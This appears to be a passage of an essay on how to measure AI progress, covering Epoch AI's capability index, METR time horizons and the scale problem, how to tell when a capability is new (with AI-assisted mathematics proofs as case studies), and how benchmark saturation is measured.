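Ho and colleagues also checked how their capability scores related to METR's results. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most single benchmarks fit less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. Under the formula, each capability increase of a given size multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, as the table shows.

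| Capability (C) | Time horizon from the formula | Added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | |
| 2.0 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2.5 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| 3.0 | 11 hours | 9 hours 14 minutes |

At the pace that Ho and colleagues found for the best models, 0.55 units a year, each row takes about 11 months. A graph of the left-hand column is a straight line, which suggests steady improvement, while a graph of the middle column stays almost flat for two years and then rises steeply. Someone who posts the first graph to show that AI is improving gradually doesn't disagree about what happened with someone who posts the second to show that it is taking off, because both graphs describe the same models.

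By the same formula, the ECI grows steadily if the time horizon keeps doubling at the same rate, but grows more slowly each year if the time horizon gains the same number of minutes annually.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Neither graph shows how large the advance "really" was. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August, that no present measure can. The argument starts from the need for an interval scale, on which one unit stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere. "Hitting a wall" and "a big leap" both compare gaps, so they mean something only on such a scale.

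Lewis then points out that two links connect a number to the thing people care about. A score on a mathematics test measures skill at answering its questions, and that skill is related to being good at mathematics. Loose links are enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. To compare sizes, both links would have to be almost as exact as a law of nature. Sprinting comes close, since someone who takes twice as long over 100 metres is about half as fast. Speed also helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

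The intervals on the ECI depend on which curve the modeller chooses. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the scores about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, so the benchmark data can barely distinguish between the two curves. But the choice can reverse which of two advances is bigger. On the S-curve with a slope of 1, an advance from 88% to 99% is 2.6 times the size of an advance from 27% to 50% on the same benchmark. On the straight line, it is about half the size.

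Lewis does not think this alone ruins the index. The ECI already correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so switching to another sensible curve would mostly change details. The more serious problem is that the method uses the same curve for every benchmark and varies only its position and slope. There is no obvious reason why scores on geography, coding and mathematics should all rise with general capability in the same pattern. If the curve's shape could differ between benchmarks, the data would determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

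The argument is also that the benchmarks depend on the models, because people design new tests to separate the best current systems. If progress slows but test designers respond with benchmarks that magnify ever smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The slope α should correct for this, but only if the shared curve is right. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they appeared around the time that developers introduced "reasoning" models trained for such work. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from the choice of tests. Lewis concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply and the index may have corrected for this properly.

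Lewis argues that absurd conclusions would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon, even though the horizon seems to avoid these problems because it is measured in fixed units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would make a single version update a greater advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. This result doesn't depend on one noisy measurement, because when a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it, and any larger increase adds more.

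Lewis suggests that the explosion may occur because the time a person takes on a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might answer an exam question in an hour that would take a beginner months of study, but few people would call the student a thousand times more capable. On that view, one should take the logarithm of the time horizon, which brings back the straight line. Lewis does not claim that the straight line is correct either, and concludes that present measurements give only a rough indication of capability.

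### Replies to the argument

Epoch AI claims less for its index than many of the people who share its graphs do. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls single values meaningless by themselves and compares the index to an IQ test. It describes the scale as linear, so "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, but adds that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. When the index was launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Lewis could agree with most of this, but rejects Epoch AI's further claim that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress.

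In a version of the index that included older models, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had felt that GPT-4 was the bigger step. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable because they rest on little data. Lewis's explanation is that the size of the gaps was an artefact of the method. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, and the conflict with people's impressions is a problem for anyone who wants to use the index to measure how "impressive" a model is.

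One reader of Lewis's essay replied that even temperature depends on convention. Gas thermometers and electrical conductivity thermometers agree exactly only at the points where their makers set them to agree, and a single degree matters far more to a physicist working near absolute zero than to an astronomer. Scientists manage anyway by looking for measurements that predict the outcomes they need and checking whether the predictions hold. This is a fair defence of imperfect scales, and the ECI passes such a test when it predicts time horizons. But Lewis's essay had already discussed thermometers. Physicists eventually found a theory that explained why one temperature scale was better than the others, and they had fixed points such as freezing and boiling to check against, while AI researchers don't yet have either.

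Another reader was fairly sure that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. The formula of Ho and colleagues supports this, which removes any conflict between the two graphs. If two groups using different tasks arrive at matching intervals, the intervals may also be real. Lewis would answer that the two measures may share a distortion. METR's set joins very short tasks to longer ones in several steps, and if the longer ones separate models more sharply, time horizons would speed up for the same reason as the ECI. Agreement between the measures is some evidence that the intervals are real, but weaker evidence than if the tests had nothing in common.

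A third commenter wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis. This commenter liked revenue as an alternative but noted that, if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad option. These measures have clear units and matter in their own right, but they may lag far behind what models can do.

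The argument is less of a problem for a bet than it might seem. Two people can agree to use the ECI, or the logarithm of the time horizon, without believing that it is the true scale of capability. But they can't treat the result as proof about capability in general. A sceptic who loses a bet on the index could still hold that the tests became easier to do well on.

### Jumps measured in years of trend

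A size in points means little to most people, and a size in years is easier to grasp. The research group AI Impacts used years in its work on discontinuities, or sudden jumps, in the history of technology. The idea is to ask how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same advance:

size of jump in years = (new score − previous best score) ÷ yearly gain on the earlier trend

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.64 in Epoch AI's data when it came out on 12 September 2024. The previous record was 130, set twelve weeks earlier by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, so the gain of 6.64 points equals about 1.1 years of progress at that rate. Twelve weeks at that rate would have added only about 1.4 points, so by this measure o1-mini was about ten and a half months ahead of the trend.

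The size of the jump in years is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138, which would make the jump equal to anywhere from half a year to 1.3 years of progress. The result also depends on the baseline. The trend of 6 points a year includes several models released after o1-mini. A line based only on earlier records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, rises by only 3 points a year, which would make the jump equal to 2.2 years of progress.

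The same method gives a far more believable size for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The ECI score rose 5 points, from 149.97 to 154.98. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the step was equal to a little over four months of progress. On METR's scale, the rise from 293 to 719 minutes is 1.3 doublings, or just over five months at one doubling every four months, which is about the rate implied by the formula of Ho and colleagues. The update added more minutes than all earlier progress combined, but it was equal to only four or five months of recent progress when measured in ECI points or doublings, which have risen more steadily. Opus 4.6 did not set a record on the ECI, because GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 155.07 in December 2025.

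The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would shrink further using METR's result for private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10% when METR left out the public tasks. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at 293 minutes while Opus 4.6's fell to 431, the step would be about half a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the trend rate.

Measuring in years removes the arbitrary zero and unit. Dividing the jump by the yearly trend gives the same number of years whether Epoch AI expresses both in index points or in the paper's smaller units. But the method still requires an interval scale. Suppose a time horizon doubles every four months and has grown from 37 to 293 minutes in the past year, a gain of 256 minutes. Over the next four months it doubles again, on schedule, and adds 293 minutes. If the trend is measured in minutes per year, this is a jump of 1.1 years, but on a logarithmic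 scale there is no jump. The method therefore works only on a scale where the earlier trend was roughly straight.

It also assumes that a point gained during the jump represents as much progress as a point gained during the trend. This is more plausible if the trend is recent and covers a similar range of scores. The assumption is weakest when the tests change at the same time as the models, as happened with o1-mini, which came out just as benchmarks for reasoning were multiplying. If Lewis is right about those benchmarks, they account for some of o1-mini's 1.1 years. Determining whether a jump began a new trend requires further tests on the models that followed.

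### What rank order can still support

Even if we fully accept Lewis's argument and trust the index only to rank models, we can still make several useful claims, including numerical ones, because calendar time is a valid scale.

- A new model is the best so far, or no model has set a record for a year. A full stop in progress needs nothing more than this.
- A model has passed a fixed mark, such as 90% on a named benchmark. The mark doesn't have to be any particular distance from the previous record.
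- One developer is a certain number of months behind another. In Epoch AI's data, the first model from a Chinese developer to score above GPT-5 was GLM-5.1, in April 2026. The lag was eight months, however large or small the gap in capability was along the way.
- Matching an older model has become cheaper. This compares the cost of reaching the same level at two dates, so the size of a unit never comes into it.

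Rank order can show which of two steps is larger if one contains the other, because the containing step must be larger on any scale. GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 rank in that order on the index, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from o1 to o3. Rank order does not show which of two adjacent steps was larger, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lewis allows that people can sometimes judge this without a formal scale, just as most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Such judgements work when the gaps are very unequal but fail when they are similar, as they usually are in the cases people argue about.

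A ranking can show at most that there was some progress. It can't show a slowdown, an acceleration, a rise in the cost of each equal gain, or a jump measured in years of progress at the trend rate, nor can it show "significant progress" if that means progress of at least a certain size.

Even the order of two models can be uncertain. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, scoring 162.5 to 161.7, but each model's 90% interval was about six points wide. The order also depends on the skill being tested. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Someone who cares mainly about coding may have good reason to rank two models differently from the index.

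Two people who distrust every scale can still bet on a slowdown by agreeing on a benchmark score and a date. For example, they could project the present trend to the end of 2027, choose a score somewhat below the projection, and bet on whether any model reaches it by then. Their choice of score depends on a scale, but settling the bet only requires checking whether a model reached that score. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking milestones, as well as comparing models' outputs side by side, instead of reducing everything to one number.

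## When a capability counts as new

Most people who talk about AI breakthroughs have in mind something like a task that a current model does and no earlier model could do. This definition avoids the dispute over scales, because it only requires checking whether a model has passed a fixed mark. But it leaves unclear whether the model must succeed once or every time. It also depends on what older models would have done if someone had tried hard enough with them, which often nobody did.

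### One success in a thousand attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may fail at a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Suppose it has a fixed chance p of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.1%) would seem unable to do a task after ten attempts, since it would fail all ten about 99% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it would succeed at least once 63% of the time. If its successor has p = 10%, then with ten attempts each, the successor has a 65% chance of at least one success and the older model about 1%, so the capability would look new. With 1,000 attempts each, the successor is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the older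 model probably would too.

Failures can't prove that a model is unable to do something. If a model fails all n attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing every time. After 300 failures the rate could be up to 1%, and after 1,000 failures up to 0.3%. Anyone with access to the earlier models can therefore test the claim that every one of them succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts, but not the claim that none of them could do the task.

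The formula applies to a single problem, so an average success rate over many problems can mislead. Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in mathematics on its first attempt. If it had a 0.4% chance on every problem, 1,000 attempts at each would solve about 98% of them, but if it could solve only the same 0.4% every time, extra attempts would add nothing. Rybin thinks the second case is mostly right, but wants more experiments.

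Extra attempts also help only if someone can pick out the right answer. A computer can test a program or check a proof written in a formal language. But if an expert needs a day to check each proof, checking 1,000 attempts would take about four years of work. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood warns that published successes leave out the times AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

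Elicitation, the effort people put into getting a model to show what it can do, includes more than repeated attempts. People can also let the model reason for longer, have one copy check another's work, or suggest an approach. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reports that each tenfold increase in the computing power OpenAI's o1 used to answer added about the same number of percentage points to its accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition. Combining methods multiplies the work, so ten parallel copies, ten rounds of checking and ten suggested approaches take at least 1,000 times the work of a single attempt.

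Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem more than 50 years old, after OpenAI told it not to give up. If an older model failed without that encouragement, part of the difference may be due to the prompt.

### First, reliable and affordable success

A first success is one correct result, however many failures came before it. Reliable success means getting the task right at a stated rate, such as 80% of single attempts. Affordable success means doing so below a stated cost, which should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking results.

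Making a model more reliable lowers the cost of completing a task, even if the price of each attempt stays the same. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is c/p. At $100 an attempt, a success costs $100,000 on average with a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and $200 with a model that succeeds half the time.

Whether a first success is enough depends on the task. Mathematicians need only one correct proof of a theorem, so a first success may be enough for them, but a hospital that wants a model to read scans needs it to be reliable every working day. A long time can pass between first success and reliability, and during that time it is unclear whether a prediction of "AI that can do X" has come true.

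### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Scoring each step would show a rise of nine percentage points from the first model to the last, while scoring only finished tasks would show a change from nearly always failing to usually succeeding.

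Researchers argued about this effect for years under the name "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero in arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had often produced the jump. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

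Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of the sudden jumps in scores, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a user who needs the whole answer gains a usable tool fairly suddenly. Their work undermines only the inference from a sudden jump in the score to a sudden change inside the model.

Work in 2025 found causes of sudden jumps that better scoring does not remove. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of the same small models from different random starting points. On some tasks the copies split into those that learned the task and those that did not, and the share that learned it changed smoothly with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a real jump that was due in large part to luck. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and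 colleagues gave models the plan and the facts for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, which complicates the 20-step calculation. It fell partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect that was greatly reduced by letting a model reason before each answer.

Two other papers from that year tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes rare successes more common. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. By the definition above, most of the improvement would not count as new. But in *ProRL*,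 Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Both results can be right, since the training differed, and only testing with many attempts per problem can distinguish a new ability from a rare success made more common.

In May 2026 OpenAI measured success on one famous open problem at different levels of computing power, though the score on a single problem might seem to be only yes or no.

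### The unit distance conjecture

The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that a carefully spaced grid makes the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero and infinitely many values of n.

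People chose the problem and checked the proof, and the model did the mathematics in between. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, and had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Bill Gasarch calls the proof "AI-generated" rather than "AI-assisted", although he suspects there is a continuum and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus disagrees. One reader replied that OpenAI must have adjusted the system after failed runs. Another pointed out that OpenAI's paper includes the prompt, an instruction to prove or disprove the conjecture. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so they could not settle that dispute.

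Trying many problems makes a lucky success more likely, just as repeated attempts at one problem do. A model with a 0.4% chance on each of 300 problems has a 70% chance of solving at least one. But OpenAI later measured the model's success rate on this problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that the model solved it only about half the time even with the largest budget. That rate is still far too high for the original solution to have been a fluke. Rybin estimated that the original solution cost under $100 in computing, assuming that the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the 120-page summary OpenAI published.

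The evidence about earlier models is less clear. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture with a small hint from him. Anthropic staff said that their model Claude Mythos could do it too. They used a system in which separate copies work on the problem, one copy summarises the ideas, and further copies start from the summary, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. Neither test matched OpenAI's conditions, and both came after the announcement, when the testers already knew that the conjecture was false and that the problem was worth spending money on.

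Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper with Alon, suggests a way to judge how much a hint is worth. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits (k yes-or-no choices) and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, but Gowers counts it as worth more here because nearly everyone believed the conjecture was true.

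This links the difficulty of a proof to the number of attempts needed to find it. A random guess at a 10-bit hint is right on average once in 1,024 tries, which is about the p = 0.1% in the earlier example. A 30-bit hint would take about a billion tries. A model that tries many approaches could therefore find proofs that need only short hints without being much better than its predecessor at judging which approaches are promising. Gowers guesses that the hints for this proof were fairly short. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof of the conjecture, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He still bet that AI mathematics was not about to reach a plateau.

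His colleagues disagreed about how original the result was. Arul Shankar took it as evidence that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Wood thought the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking. Both could be right if the model's advantage was that it tried approaches experts were unwilling to spend time on. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number theory but avoided the version that worked, because such calculations take a long time and often fail. On the evidence from May, the result was a first success at a new level of difficulty, and it probably reflected an improvement in an existing ability rather than a new kind.

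If GPT-5.5 could do this before anyone asked it properly, other released models may also have abilities that nobody has found. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic engineer, called the Mythos result a sign of "serious overhang", meaning a backlog of such abilities. Breakthroughs could therefore continue for a while after models stopped improving, as people spent more effort on the models they already had. A breakthrough refutes the claim that models have stopped improving entirely only if older models fail under the same conditions.

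The conjecture also shows why a bet needs to state the task exactly. Erdős's original statement allowed n^(1+C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The mathematician Levent Alpöge wrote a one-page disproof of this statement, and Reservoir, a catalogue of software for the proof checker Lean, lists a formal version. Alpöge's result is weaker than OpenAI's, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, while OpenAI's ε stays fixed. If a model had found only the weaker disproof, whether it had "disproved the unit distance conjecture" would depend on which version the bet used.

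### The Jacobian conjecture

In May, Gasarch described a possible future in which such successes would be rare, because this one needed a counterexample, an interesting problem and existing mathematics. Two months later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It held that if such a map has an inverse near every point, it has a single polynomial inverse that works everywhere. Alpöge's map, in three variables, sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The two-variable case remains open.

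Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the problem and Anthropic's Claude Fable with working on it during the football World Cup final. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a separate proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They credit Fable for "work leading to the map", which could mean anything from a useful calculation to the whole discovery. How Alpöge prompted Fable was not public that July, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

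Simple guessing explains this result less well. The map's determinant must be constant, but it could have 1,329 other terms, all of which have to cancel. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. He then gives a geometric explanation, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, that makes the map look less miraculous. If Fable found that structure, it did more than try many candidates, but if Alpöge supplied it, the ability was partly his. Testing whether an earlier Claude could have done the same would require giving it Fable's prompts and the same computing time.

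### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the hardest case for dividing the credit between human and AI. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

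The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude could find it together, but not what Claude would have done with less guidance or what Alpöge would have done with an older model. Nobody can test the second fairly now, because Alpöge knows the proof. The best substitute would be to save everything he told Claude and give earlier models the same guidance, although some of it probably responded to what Claude had just produced and might not suit them.

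The proofs of VP ≠ VNP involved less human guidance, judging by the published credits. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November 2026, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, and the determinant is easy to compute. The proofs show that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

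Two companies had proofs on the same day, which makes a lucky run by one model less likely but does not show that the previous generation of models would have failed. This result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis both establish statements that most experts already believed, which makes them much stronger evidence of a new ability than the unit distance result. That result was a counterexample to a widely believed conjecture and could have come from trying many unlikely ideas, which reassured Gowers in May. However, the length of the new proofs does not show how long the hints would be, and without tests of older models under equal conditions, the proofs do not show when the ability appeared.

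### Solving a problem and understanding it

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, 25 Fields medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding. They wrote that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value a problem partly for the tools people invent while trying to solve it. When Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost settled a related question of Erdős's about distances, their methods helped solve many other problems. Thomas Bloom asked whether the unit distance result had taught mathematicians anything about geometry, and his answer was only a "moderated yes".

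A bet is easier to settle if it uses a proxy for understanding, such as solved problems. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, while experts might argue for a decade about whether it brought understanding. A bettor who cares about understanding could count later results that use the new method, but those take years to appear. It is reasonable to bet on solved problems, as long as neither side later treats the outcome as a measure of mathematical insight.

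"New ideas" is a poor criterion for a similar reason. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance something specific that language models will not be able to do. One candidate on his list is generating new knowledge, but he finds this hard to define formally because most new things come from applying old ideas to different problems. A sceptic could say that the unit distance proof applies old ideas to a different problem, but could say the same of much good human mathematics.

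### A test for a new capability

A usable rule has five conditions. The times below are rough estimates for a task that a model can attempt in hours.

| Condition | What it requires | What it costs in time |
|---|---|---|
| Task fixed in advance | The exact statement, the permitted help and the form of a correct answer | Days to write, then an open-ended wait for a model that succeeds |
| Earlier models rerun | The same prompts, tools and computing budget, with 300 failures and no success to support a rate below 1% | Days of computing. Longer if a developer has withdrawn the models or never released them |
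| Stated success rate | About 100 attempts by the new model, enough to place a rate near 50% within ten percentage points | Days if a computer can check the answers, months if experts must |
| Cost limit | A limit on total spending per success, including failures and people's time | None if someone keeps records. Months or years if the first success is too expensive and prices must fall |
| No leaked answers | A search of the training data, and no web access to solutions published since | Days to weeks, with the developer's help |

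The first condition excludes many surprises, because it requires the task to be fixed before a model does it. In those cases, researchers can write new problems of the same kind and test both the old and new models on them. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 was somewhat similar. It consisted of ten research-level problems that their authors had already solved, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten. Because the authors had the answers, a failure could not mean that the problem was impossible, but grading still needed experts.

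Older models can still be used in such a test if their training ended before the proof appeared and they have no access to the web, because they can't have learned the proof. Soon after the solution to a famous problem is published, new models can no longer be tested on it.

A bet on a first success alone can resolve very quickly, since independent checks of the Jacobian counterexample appeared on the day it was announced. The full test would more often take weeks or months. The unit distance result comes close to passing it. Erdős stated the problem decades ago, nobody had published an answer, and OpenAI's model has a measured success rate of about half, but earlier models have not had a fair trial. Running GPT-5.5 300 times without a hint would cost about $30,000 at Rybin's upper estimate of $100 a run.

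## Benchmark saturation

Claims that AI has stalled often rest on benchmark scores that have stopped rising. The models may have stopped improving, or they may still be improving in ways the test can no longer measure.

### Why scores can level off while models improve

The simplest reason is that no score can exceed 100%. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, dropped the set from its Intelligence Index because the best models had saturated it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test was released in November 2023, and that the best score about two years later was 87.7%. After that, the top score could rise by at most 12.3 points, however much the models improved.

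The highest score a model can earn on a benchmark by answering correctly is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. If 4% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A model that scores 98% must have matched some of the errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as wrong labels, biases or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

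The questions that models still get wrong may also differ in kind from the ones they get right. HLE-Diamond, a test of expert-level questions, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, or 68% overall. If later models reasoned perfectly but knew no more than Opus 5.5, the score would stop at 79%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found a similar imbalance on questions that people find easy. The best models got 96–98% of them right, and 73% of the wrong answers from all the models tested involved visual perception. A stall in the last few points of that test would therefore be better evidence of a limit in visual perception than of a limit in reasoning.

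### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and the top score is approaching the highest that seems achievable. They call it stagnated if the scores are close together but well below that maximum. Neither definition depends on human performance, because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that all outperform people.

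Someone who claims that AI has reached a plateau needs evidence from a stagnated benchmark, where scores have stopped rising well below the maximum. On a saturated benchmark, even a far better model could hardly score higher, so flat scores are expected whether or not AI keeps improving. If the best models all score about 40% on a sound test, a better model has plenty of room to score higher.

Stagnation is only weak evidence of a lasting halt. Akhtar and colleagues note that it can come from limits in the models, noise in the scores or a test that is too coarse. It can also end, as it did on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a summary of the study from June, write that models were stuck on that benchmark until a breakthrough in how developers built the models.

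The definition of a stagnated benchmark compares rival models' scores at one date, while a plateau claim is about change over time. Suppose the best models of five companies score 40–41% in January and 60–61% in December. The benchmark counts as stagnated in both months, even though scores rose by 20 points. A plateau claim therefore also requires the highest score to have stayed flat for a stated period.

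### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster with an index from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error one would expect in that gap:

error = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

index = exp(−R²)

- **s₁** and **s₅** are the scores of the first and fifth models, as shares between 0 and 1.
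- **n** is the number of questions.
- **α** is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the size of the test counts. The default is 0.5.

The first line is based on the usual formula for sampling error, which also gives an opinion poll its margin of error. The error is smaller for a test with more questions, just as the margin is smaller for a poll of more people. R is the gap divided by that error. The last line turns R into the index, which is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 "high" saturation and one of at least 0.9 "very high".

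Suppose the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions.

1. With α = 0.5, the test counts as 10,000^0.5 = 100 questions.
2. The error is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 100) = 0.0404, or about four percentage points.
3. R is 0.02 / 0.0404 = 0.495, so the gap is about half the error.
4. The index is exp(−0.495²) = 0.78, which is high saturation.

With α = 1, the calculation counts all 10,000 questions. The error shrinks to 0.4 points, R rises to 4.95 and the index is practically zero, which reverses the conclusion even though the scores and the test are the same.

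Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 to keep the result from depending too strongly on the size of the test. Treating 10,000 questions as 100 would make sense if many were near copies, which a model tends to get right or wrong together, but only an extremely repetitive test would justify so large a reduction. The formula also treats the two models' errors as unrelated, although both models answer the same questions. If they tend to fail on the same ones, the error in the gap is even smaller. But α = 1 leaves out other sources of noise, such as the wording of the prompt and mistakes by the grader. The best value probably lies between 0.5 and 1 and differs from test to test.

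The choice matters for real benchmarks too. The table takes five examples from the study and recalculates the index with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, updated regularly) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (mathematics problems) | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
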